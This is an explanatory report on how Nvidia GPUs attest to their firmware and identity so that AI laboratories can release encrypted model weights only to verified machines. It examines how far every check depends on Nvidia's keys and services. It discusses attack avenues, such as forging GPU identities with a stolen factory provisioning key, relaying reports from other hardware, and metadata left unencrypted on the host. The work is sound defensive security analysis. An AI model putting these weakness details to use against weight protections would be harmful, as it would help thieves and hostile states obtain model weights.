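# GPU attestation and the problem of trusting the chipmaker's keys

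## What attestation is and why model weights depend on it

In remote attestation, one computer sends another signed evidence of what hardware it is and what software it is running. A component inside the first computer records the computer's state and signs the record with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature and compares the record with the state it expects. Websites that accept fingerprint logins can use attestation to check the device that read the fingerprint, and companies can use it to keep compromised laptops off their networks. More recently, chipmakers have built attestation into AI accelerators, the processors that run large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs).

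AI laboratories are interested in attestation mainly as a way to protect model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the laboratory's permission or its safeguards. A thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

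Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI laboratory Anthropic, describes them as too immature for large models. A laboratory therefore has to give a decryption key to a machine, often in someone else's building, and it needs a reason to believe that the machine will not leak the decrypted weights.

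### Hashes, signatures and the bottom of the chain

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that works as a fingerprint of the file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

Public-key signatures use two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot produce a new signature with that key alone. A valid signature therefore shows that someone was able to use the private key, but not whether that person was the owner acting freely, the owner acting under orders, or a thief.

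A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The signer's own key needs a certificate too, and the chain continues up to a root certificate, which its owner has signed with its own key. Cryptography can't prove who owns the root key, so a checker accepts the root because somebody put it on the checker's list of trusted roots.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and the vendor can usually update it. To attest to its firmware, a device takes a measurement, which is a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and stores it where later software cannot alter it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a computer with three layers: code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the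 operating system's kernel before starting that. The read-only code has no layer beneath it to measure it, so somebody outside the machine has to vouch for it. Such a component is called a root of trust, and every later check depends on the assumption that it is trustworthy.

A matching measurement identifies the firmware but doesn't show whether it is any good. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the field's specifications, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash is meaningful only when connected to something real, such as an audit of the code.

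The last tool is the confidential virtual machine. Cloud companies divide one physical computer into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor controls them, and ordinarily whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor can't access. Intel and AMD both sell processors that do this. AI models run mostly on the GPU, so the GPU needs protection too, and Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode for this. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it over. The GPU then decrypts it in its own private memory.

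### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues wrote RFC 9334 for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The document, which has informational status, provides a vocabulary that most of the industry, including Nvidia, now uses, but it specifies no protocol. It calls an attestation report "Evidence", and five of the roles it defines matter here.

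| Role | What it does | Who fills it for an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Takes measurements and signs the attestation report | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's signing key and its ability to measure itself | Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the approved measurements | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Checks the report and issues a verdict | Nvidia's cloud service, or software that the customer runs |
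| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The laboratory, through its key server |

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, openly describes the company in the IETF's terms as both endorser and reference value provider. For GPUs, Nvidia distributes endorsements and reference values from a single public service, according to a page on the IETF wiki. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes two more Nvidia services, a cloud verifier called the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service and a revocation service that reports whether certificates are still valid.

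Nvidia fills three of the five roles, and arguably part of a fourth, since it also designs the attester. The verifier's role is the easiest for a customer to take over, because Nvidia supplies a version that runs locally. But a local verifier still needs Nvidia's endorsements and reference values to check a report.

RFC 9334 does not forbid one company from holding several roles, but it warns implementers to check whether the security properties they assumed still hold "despite the lack of separation". If a bank's accountant also audits its books, the books may be accurate, but the audit gives little extra reason to believe they are.

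### Attested key release

Birkholz and colleagues list protecting a machine-learning model as one use of attestation, including when the attacker is the customer who owns the device. This is done through attested key release, in which a key server hands over a decryption key only after the machine's attestation reports pass. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for GPU servers. The steps below follow that version, with preparatory steps added.

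1. The laboratory encrypts the weights, puts the decryption key on a key server in an environment it trusts, and ships the encrypted weights to the data centre.
2. The data centre's operator starts a confidential virtual machine with a GPU attached. A small program inside the virtual machine contacts the key server and asks for the key.
3. The key server sends back a nonce, an unpredictable number that the signed reports must contain. Without it, an attacker could replay an old report from a time when the machine was in good order.
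4. The program collects a report from the processor and another from the GPU and sends both to the key server.
5. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values. Nvidia's design allows the laboratory's own checking software to pass the GPU's report on to Nvidia's remote service and wait for the verdict.
6. If the reports pass and the laboratory's policy allows it, the key server delivers the key into the confidential virtual machine.
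7. Software there decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the model starts.

Both reports have to pass, because a sound virtual machine attached to a counterfeit GPU would deliver the weights to the counterfeit. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, sets an "all-or-nothing" rule, under which the relying party releases secrets only when the verifier has established that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs belong together and that each is trustworthy. The draft also assumes that the hardware stays fixed afterwards, so the verdict no longer covers the machine if somebody plugs in another GPU.

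In step 5, the usual open-source key server, Trustee, sends GPU evidence to Nvidia's remote service by default, according to Nvidia's *Attestation*. A laboratory that accepts the default therefore relies on Nvidia to verify its own chip. Intel describes a similar division for its own processors, in which an Intel service verifies the processor and the Nvidia service verifies the GPU.

Mistakenly approving a hostile machine at this stage does permanent harm, because the machine can copy the weights as soon as it receives the key, and revoking a certificate the next day will not undo that. Mistakenly refusing a machine only causes some delay and perhaps leaves a server idle.

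Companies are already building on these parts. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which the AI company runs models inside a confidential virtual machine with an attested Nvidia GPU to keep customers' prompts private. Nvidia has also published a design for the harder commercial problem of letting a laboratory place its most advanced model on a customer's premises while keeping control of the weights.

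### Who stays out, and whom everyone trusts

If all of this works, the cloud operator can no longer read the weights. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a platform that can schedule the workload, monitor it and restart it after a failure, but can access only ciphertext. The same isolation shuts out other tenants on the same hardware, as well as the customer when the model runs on the customer's premises. Nvidia acknowledges that an operator can still switch the machine off and that a bug in the model-serving software can leak data from inside the protected environment. It also puts most physical attacks out of scope and advises keeping the servers in a physically secure data centre.

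Nvidia lists the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator as parties from whom its design protects the model, but not itself. Any scheme of this type needs a trusted party at its root. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this requires a guarantee from outside the system that the hardware root of trust is uncompromised, for instance that its private key has not leaked. Birkholz and colleagues explain that an attacker who compromises the process that puts keys into devices can forge reports.

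*Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that confidential computing replaces dependence on the cloud provider with dependence on the hardware vendor. It calls collusion between the two "extremely difficult to carry out in practice, let alone keep secret". That seems right for ordinary commercial crime, although the brief gives no argument for it. The claim is less reassuring if the attacker is an intelligence service, which might steal the vendor's keys without the vendor's knowledge, or compel the vendor to help and keep quiet.

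RAND's framework for protecting model weights includes intelligence services among the possible attackers. Drawing on the literature and interviews with 32 experts, RAND sorted attackers into five categories by capability and defined five security levels for defenders, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as protection for a laboratory that has become the priority target of a state. RAND's highest category of attacker covers top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. *Threat Model*, part of a newer standard for SL5, describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with up to $1 billion and can use access that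 their state has developed over decades.

RAND made minor revisions to its report in June 2024, and later work has extended the framework. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026, updated in June) turns the highest level into 43 concrete controls, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the approach to research know-how and gives it a separate five-level scale, while SL1 to SL5 remain the reference for weights.

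According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available. This is sensible advice, but it makes part of the defence depend on keys that belong to one company. At SL5, the attacker is a state making its greatest effort, and it could attack that company instead of the laboratory.

What does a valid attestation report still prove if a state has coerced or penetrated the chipmaker? Could the hardware's owners, several parties acting jointly, or evidence that doesn't depend on the chipmaker's key replace the chipmaker?

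## How an Nvidia GPU identifies itself and signs a report

Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the Volta generation. In Turing and Ampere it added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against attackers who physically disturb a chip to make it skip a check. Ampere also had an early proof of concept of the attestation protocol, according to the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. Hopper, best known for the H100, was the first generation with an on-chip root of trust and with measured boot, in which the chip records hashes of its firmware as it starts.

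Nvidia has published overviews of the H100's design but no full specification. The most detailed account from outside the company is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They used a server with eight H100s but gave only one to a confidential virtual machine, because their system did not support more. The GPU's firmware is closed, so they recorded what went in and out. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU. They also replaced libraries that Nvidia's closed software uses with modified versions, and intercepted certificates and attestation reports as Nvidia's tools fetched them. They compared the results with Nvidia's patents, which give more detail than its white papers but cover many possible designs. Their account is therefore stronger on the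 messages between GPU and driver than on what happens inside the chip.

### The device key

During manufacture, each GPU gets its own key, which Nvidia calls the Device Identity Key. The private half is stored in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can be set once and never reset. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the public half is stored in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory attached to the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude from the patents that only a security processor called SEC2 can read the fuses.

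A signature made with this key identifies the chip only if nobody else has the key, which depends partly on how the key got into the fuses. A machine on the production line can generate the key and write it into the chip, but the machine's owner could have kept a copy. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key from its own electrical noise, set its own fuses and output only the matching public key.

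Gu and colleagues describe the key as burned into the chip during manufacturing. That fits either method, as does storing the public half in the EEPROM. Neither they nor Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say which method Nvidia uses or whether Nvidia keeps copies of the key.

Nvidia has said slightly more about its networking hardware. In its guide to the GB200 switch tray, the unit that connects the GPUs in a rack, Nvidia states that the private identity keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves". If the same holds for GPUs, Nvidia has no copies. But the guide gives customers no way to check this, even for the switch tray. Even if the keys are generated on the chip, Nvidia would also have designed the random-number generator, and could work out the keys without copying them if it could predict the generator's output.

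### From power-on to a signing key

The device key signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports. The GPU derives the attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so the derivation depends on the boot sequence.

In 2024 an Nvidia engineer gave the order in a thread about the H100's root of trust on Nvidia's developer forum. An external security chip comes first if the board has one, followed by three small processors on the H100 itself: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and Gu and colleagues describe most of the steps.

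1. The external chip, made by Microchip, controls the flash memory that holds firmware. It authenticates the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP starts from read-only code inside the GPU, which authenticates the same firmware a second time.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the GSP's first piece of firmware. The message also contains a SHA-384 hash, a public key and an RSA signature, with a key of about 3,000 bits.
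4. The FSP checks the signature and starts this firmware, which then loads and checks the much larger program that manages the GPU.
5. The GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step, because it happens entirely inside the chip.

These checks make up what engineers call secure boot: the GPU refuses firmware without a valid signature. Measured boot runs alongside and refuses nothing.

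In step 3, the driver supplies the public key along with the signature. Anyone can make a signature that matches a public key of their own, so the check is useful only if the FSP can recognise the key as Nvidia's, presumably by comparing it with a value fixed in the chip. The Linux kernel documentation does not describe that comparison. If the FSP does make it, whoever holds Nvidia's firmware-signing key decides what the GPU will run.

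The GPU then derives the attestation key. Gu and colleagues say that it mathematically mixes its fused secret with specific firmware measurements, but they don't name the function or list the measurements. In outline, if *S* is the secret, *F* the firmware and H a hash function, the GPU computes a seed

*k* = KDF(*S*, H(*F*))

and generates the attestation key pair from *k*. KDF stands for key derivation function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The Trusted Computing Group has standardised this kind of scheme under the name DICE. Nvidia follows DICE in its BlueField-3 network processor, and the GPU appears to use the same pattern.

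With this construction, the same chip with the same firmware gets the same key at every start, but changing one bit of *F* produces an unrelated key. Firmware that receives only *k* cannot recover *S*, so an attacker who takes over that firmware can misuse the current attestation key but can't compute the key the same chip would have with different firmware.

None of this protects against somebody who has a copy of the secrets in the fuses. That person could compute *k* for any firmware on an ordinary computer. Even more simply, they could use the device key to sign a certificate for an attestation key they had generated themselves.

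It is also unclear which processor signs the report. Nvidia's patents suggest that SEC2 does, while Gu and colleagues take the 2023 talk to mean that the FSP does. According to the Nvidia engineer on the forum, a separate partition of the GSP signs it. Gu and colleagues, who discuss only SEC2 and the FSP, argue that the choice doesn't affect security because both are inside the trusted boundary. They are right if the adversary is a cloud operator, who is outside that boundary. The choice matters more if the threat is hostile firmware with a valid Nvidia signature, because firmware on the signing processor is best placed to misuse the key.

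### Five certificates and the keys behind them

To check a report, a verifier needs a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to a root it already trusts. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain.

| Certificate | Key it vouches for | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The GPU, with its device key | GPU |
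| Device identity | The device key | Nvidia's provisioning authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioning authority's key | The model authority | Driver |
| Model | The model authority's key | The root authority | Driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key | The root authority itself | Driver |

The verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. The other certificates can safely come from an untrusted source, because each one carries a signature from the level above. In Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slightly different account, the driver builds the device identity certificate from the public key in the EEPROM. The two accounts are compatible if the EEPROM also holds the provisioning authority's signature.

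Nvidia holds the upper three keys, and where it keeps them matters in practice. For GPUs, Nvidia's published descriptions give little beyond the certificates' names. For the switch tray, Nvidia (2026) states that an internal service stores and manages the root authority and that the intermediate authority is at Nvidia's headquarters. Below the intermediate authority, Nvidia describes several provisioning authorities for each manufacturing facility, which directly certify each device.

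GPUs probably follow the same plan, though this is an inference. Their chain has a certificate called "Provisioner" in the corresponding position, and Nvidia publishes a device root with two tiers of intermediate certificates below it, which matches the upper three levels of the GPU chain. This arrangement also suits production, since a factory can certify chips on the line without using the root key. It is an open question how many provisioning keys exist for GPUs, what hardware protects them and how many people must approve their use.

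If the inference is right, the system's security depends on the provisioning keys at factories as well as the well-guarded root key at headquarters. A verifier that trusts the root normally accepts a device certificate from any provisioning authority beneath it. A thief who copied one factory's provisioning key could therefore issue identities for GPUs that do not exist, each with a valid chain to Nvidia's root.

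The switch tray differs from the GPU in one respect. Besides Nvidia's own security chips it contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that holds the private half of one attestation key. Nvidia certifies that key, but the maker of the TPM certifies another key in the same chip. A second company therefore vouches for part of the tray's identity, whereas every certificate in the H100's chain leads to Nvidia. (Some of Nvidia's networking devices also have room for a customer's own certificates.)

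The H100's device key is an elliptic-curve key, which can be much shorter than an RSA key of the same strength. For the switch tray, Nvidia specifies ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature method, on the P-384 curve, with SHA-384 for the hashes. The GPU very likely uses the same combination, although Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mention only a "unique identity key pair". Anyone with an H100 can check, because the device key's certificate names the key's algorithm.

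### The encrypted session and the report

Before the GPU does any confidential work, it sets up an encrypted session with the driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating the components of a computer. The driver makes the requests, and the GSP answers them.

In SPDM's key exchange, each side sends a public value computed from a fresh random secret. Both sides can then calculate the same shared secret, but an eavesdropper cannot. The device also signs its part of the exchange, so a malicious host between the two cannot substitute its own values without being detected.

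On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys that the two sides derive from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 are for the copy engines, which move bulk data. The keys differ by direction of transfer and level of software privilege. The encrypted data passes through a shared buffer because the GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory.

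The session also ties the report to the GPU that processes the customer's data. Without this, a host could obtain a valid report from one genuine GPU while passing the data to something else.

To get a report, the verifier generates a nonce, and the driver passes it to the GPU in a request for measurements. In a verifier log that a user posted in *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, the software then confirms that the nonce matches the one it generated. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of metadata that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record contains the measurement's type, its size, and the hash itself. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key.

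Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud sort the measured items into several groups:

- hardware settings fixed at manufacture, such as fuses that control debugging
- firmware from the EEPROM
- microcode, meaning low-level code for the GPU's internal processors, that the driver loads at start-up
- settings that the hardware takes on during start-up, such as the firewall that blocks the host from GPU memory
- states that software sets later, some of which can change while the GPU is running

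The report also records whether confidential mode is on, off or in a developer setting that disables the protections. The host selects the mode, so the customer needs this entry to check that it selected the right one.

The measurements follow the hardware closely enough that a repair can change them. Technicians can permanently disable a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU by setting fuses, and the GPU then works normally. But Nvidia had to warn customers that attestation could fail after this repair with older drivers, even though nobody had attacked the GPU.

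The records cover less of the driver than their names suggest. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver. The grouping in the 2023 talk suggests that the "driver" records measure microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU, while the modified program ran on the main processor. The attestation of the confidential virtual machine is meant to detect that change, which is another reason why a key server needs both reports.

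### What stayed closed to outside researchers

Gu and colleagues also tested how well the H100's confidential mode shuts out the host. The GPU exposes a 16-megabyte window of control registers, small storage cells through which software changes its settings. The researchers tried to read the entire window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned values fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02% with it on, which left 1,042 readable locations. Nvidia does not publish what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the 1,042 were dangerous and asked Nvidia to explain them.

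The researchers then examined six paths by which data travels between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of commands to the GSP are encrypted, but most of the surrounding bookkeeping is in plain text. A malicious host can see when commands occur, and it might reorder, repeat or drop some of them by altering pointers in the shared memory. The duration of large transfers reveals something about their size. Signals that tell the driver when the GPU has finished erasing memory are also unprotected. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

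None of these weaknesses exposed a device key or the encrypted contents of a command. The larger gap is in the sixth path, which carries data, including model weights, for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on GPUs. Because the CUDA software is closed-source, the researchers marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They saw the software fetch the right kinds of encryption keys but could only reason about how it used them.

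*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later provided some indirect evidence. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 gibibytes from a newer B200 GPU to the confidential virtual machine, where the decryption library processed 8.44 gibibytes, about what one would expect if the GPU had encrypted the whole transfer. However, they were measuring speed and did not audit security.

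In another forum thread, *About CE and SEC2*, a user who had found the names of the copy engines and SEC2 in the driver's code asked how they worked. Nvidia replied that these were internal names for parts of the chip and added, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further," though it invited the user to say if more was needed. Nvidia may have good commercial reasons for withholding the details, but without them customers cannot check the most sensitive part of the design, the code that handles the secret and signs the report.

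### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, kept the general design but may have changed the boot sequence. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell, much as the FSP does on Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation, however, describes a single procedure for both generations, which the FSP leads and which doesn't involve SEC2. The two accounts may describe different Blackwell chips or different ways of starting the same chip.

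The clearest change is in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented encrypted NVLink transfers as part of the Hopper design in 2023. Gu and colleagues report that the mode Nvidia later released for using several Hopper GPUs together left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. This is a serious limitation for large models, because their weights and intermediate results are spread across many GPUs. NVLink encryption works on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on B200s with it turned on and lost about 1.5% of throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Each GPU still has its own SPDM session with the driver, so a machine with eight GPUs needs eight sessions.

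Nvidia says in its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* that confidential mode on a single B200 is ready for general use but doesn't support replacing session keys during operation. Both generations still pass data through the shared buffer. Processor makers are working on a replacement called trusted I/O, which would let an attested GPU read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication that trusted I/O needs.

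The following generation, Vera Rubin, extends attestation from a GPU or a server to a rack. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches have to attest as one system. They listed binding separate components together as an unsolved problem for the industry. Even if every component produces a valid report, the signatures alone do not show that all the signers are in the same rack. An attacker could relay a report from a genuine component in another building, or substitute a different part.

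A verifier for a whole rack may also have to trust more than one Nvidia root and many issuing keys. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a separate "platform" root for the Vera Rubin switch tray, with one intermediate authority beneath it and four issuing authorities below that. The rack's network adapters have their own certificates, which Nvidia installs during manufacturing. It is not yet clear whether the Rubin GPU keeps the H100's five-certificate chain, or how its device key gets into the chip.

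## How the report is checked, and which checks depend on Nvidia

To check an attestation report, a verifier needs a root certificate, current revocation data and a list of approved measurements. For a GPU, all three come from Nvidia, whether the verifier runs in Nvidia's cloud, on the customer's own server or at another company.

### Checking who signed the report

The verifier first sends the machine a nonce and rejects any report that comes back with a different one. This check needs no key of its own, but it proves nothing until the verifier has also checked the signature that covers the nonce.

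Next, the verifier follows the GPU's certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root and compares that root with its own stored copy. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives the copy's file name in the Python version of the software as `verifier_device_root.pem` and suggests reinstalling the software if the file is missing. A customer therefore normally gets the verifier and the trusted root in the same download. Nvidia also publishes its device root on a separate certificate website, so a customer can compare the two copies. That would expose tampering with one download, but both copies still come from Nvidia.

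The attestation key's certificate also contains a firmware identifier, which has to match the report. Because the GPU derives the key partly from its firmware, a mismatch would suggest that the key belongs to a different firmware version from the one the report describes.

The verifier then queries Nvidia's revocation service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a common internet standard. The service replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and signs the reply. The sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours and shows that another Nvidia certificate authority issued the service's own certificate.

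Revocation is especially important because the GPU's certificates practically never expire. In a sample verdict published by Intel (2026), the expiry date is 31 December 9999. If somebody extracts the key from one GPU, Nvidia would normally retire that key by revoking its certificate.

Oracle's *Online Certificate Status Protocol* explains that a "good" answer means nobody has revoked the certificate, but not necessarily that anybody ever issued it. Nvidia's documentation lists the three answers without defining them, so it is unclear whether its service would detect a serial number that Nvidia never issued. This would matter if a thief signed false certificates with a stolen Nvidia key.

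Finally, the verifier checks the signature on the report with the public key in the attestation certificate. If this and the earlier checks pass, the report is fresh and was signed with a key that Nvidia vouches for, but these checks don't show whether Nvidia approves of the firmware.

### Comparing the measurements

Nvidia publishes its reference values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, or RIMs. Each GPU needs two, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. Nvidia generates these files when it builds each driver and VBIOS version, according to its *Introduction* to the RIM service.

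The verifier reads the two version numbers and downloads the matching files. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the example of `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, the file for one version of the H100 driver. Each file contains a numbered list of measurements, and each entry has a SHA-384 hash and a flag that shows whether the entry is active. Nvidia signs the whole file and includes the certificates for the signing key, so the verifier must check a second certificate chain and send more revocation queries.

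The format also allows several acceptable hashes in one entry. Some variation between healthy GPUs is legitimate, as the memory repairs on Hopper showed.

The verifier now has two lists, which must not both have an active entry at the same position. It compares the active entries with the hashes in the report, and the GPU fails if any entry doesn't match. A reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* confirms that the driver file covers only firmware loaded onto the GPU, not the driver program itself.

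The user who started that thread also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply gave no method. A laboratory could record the hashes from a GPU it already trusts and require later hashes to match, which would at least reveal a change. But it can't work out what the hashes should be, because the firmware is closed.

### What the verdict contains

Nvidia's cloud verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), returns its result as a signed token in a format standardised by the IETF. The token is a list of named statements, called claims in the standard. Nvidia publishes the public key for checking the token's signature at a fixed web address.

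Intel's sample covers two Blackwell GPUs. The table shows some of its claims, with meanings from Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

| Claim | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The whole request passed |
| `eat_nonce` | 64 hexadecimal digits | The nonce used for this attestation |
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | The GPU's model |
| `ueid` | a 48-digit number | An identifier for this particular GPU |
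| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | The report's signature is valid |
| `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` | good | The revocation service's answer |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified` | true | The signature on the VBIOS reference values is valid |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference values |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |

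A laboratory can base its policy on the overall result alone or on individual claims. It could list the identifiers of the GPUs it has bought and accept only those, or require a particular VBIOS version. Such rules make the policy stricter, but they still rely on Nvidia's statements about the GPU.

The token contains the results of the checks but omits most of the data used in them. A true signature claim means that the signature passed NRAS's check, but the laboratory can't repeat the calculation from the token. The current version of the token doesn't list the measured hashes either. To check the results later, the laboratory has to keep the original report, the certificates and the two RIM files.

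The draft by Kostal and colleagues would partly fix this. It defines a common result format for several verifiers, with an optional field for the raw evidence. But the GPU's part of the result still comes from a token that an Nvidia verifier generates.

### Nvidia's cloud verifier

A customer who uses NRAS gets everything needed to check the report from Nvidia: the program, the root certificate, the reference values, the revocation answers and the key that signs the verdict. Nvidia's documentation page for this arrangement is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Nvidia opened the service for general use in July 2023, initially for the H100.

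That label is defensible, because an attacker who compromises the machine under examination may also compromise a verifier running on it, but probably not a remote one. Nvidia's *Introduction* to NRAS adds that the service runs in an attested enclave, a protected environment much like a confidential virtual machine. The enclave would help outsiders more if they could check its attestation, but the introduction describes no way to do so. NRAS may well be the safest of the three arrangements against an intruder in the customer's data centre, but it is the weakest against somebody who controls Nvidia, who would only need to make the service return a false verdict.

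Nvidia also decides what counts as a pass, and it has changed the rule. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, until December 2024 a GPU could pass with a pre-release driver whose reference values had a certificate "on hold", which in OCSP is a temporary form of revocation. Nvidia was using holds to mark pre-release software, and the token contained a warning, but a laboratory that looked only at the overall result could have accepted such drivers without choosing to. Customers now have to ask for this exception in each request. The new rule is better, but Nvidia made the change on its own servers, so the effect of customers' policies changed without the customers editing them.

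NRAS also gives Nvidia information about its customers. Nvidia says it collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to run the service, for security or for debugging. It can therefore see which GPUs a laboratory is checking and from which network. The RIM service has the same privacy notice, so using a local verifier may reveal some of this too.

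Nvidia also controls access to the services. Customers without an enterprise licence may use them to develop a confidential computing product but not to sell one. Nvidia announced that all three services would require access keys from 15 August 2025. In June 2026 Intel still described the key for NRAS as optional, but warned that requests without one could be throttled or disrupted.

### Nvidia's local verifier

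Nvidia's local verifier makes the same comparison on a machine that the customer controls, without NRAS or its signing key. It is part of an open-source Nvidia software kit, so customers can read the code, change it or write their own version. However, the verifier still gets its reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia's cloud, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*.

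According to Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification*, the caller supplies both the store of RIM files and the component that queries the revocation service. A laboratory could therefore keep its own mirror of the files instead of relying on Nvidia to deliver them. It would still rely on Nvidia to write them, because whoever runs the mirror cannot alter the files without breaking Nvidia's signatures.

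The choice of machine for the local verifier affects what the laboratory has to trust. In Nvidia's example, one program collects the GPU's report and then checks it. If that program runs inside the confidential virtual machine, the laboratory has to trust the virtual machine to check its own GPU. The processor's attestation must then cover the program, or an intruder could replace it with one that approves every report. The laboratory can avoid this by having the virtual machine send the raw GPU report to a verifier next to the key server, in a building that the laboratory controls.

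Even after a passing verdict, a GPU in confidential mode accepts no jobs until the customer's software marks it as ready. An administrator could presumably mark it ready without attesting it first, so the laboratory should rely on its key server to withhold the weights from any unchecked machine.

### Intel Trust Authority and Trustee

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can cover an Intel processor and up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one request, though NRAS still checks the GPUs. When Nvidia's token comes back, Intel checks the token's certificate, copies the claims into a larger token and signs that. The customer receives a verdict signed by Intel, but Intel has confirmed only that the GPU part of it came from Nvidia.

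Intel also offers a local option that verifies the GPU without sending the report to NRAS. Intel says this option still gets all its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's services, and presents it mainly as a way to verify the GPU when NRAS is unavailable. The local option also removes Nvidia's verdict-signing key from the process, but every key used to authenticate the GPU or its firmware still belongs to Nvidia.

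Trustee, the open-source key server, gives the laboratory more control over the final decision. Nvidia describes Trustee's three parts: a key broker that releases secrets, an attestation service that checks evidence, and a store of reference values. The laboratory can run all three itself, but GPU evidence goes to NRAS unless the laboratory changes the default. The line `type = "Remote"` sets this default in *Chapter 3. Configure*, a guide by the software company Red Hat to its version of Trustee. Red Hat says this saves customers from configuring GPU reference values by hand.

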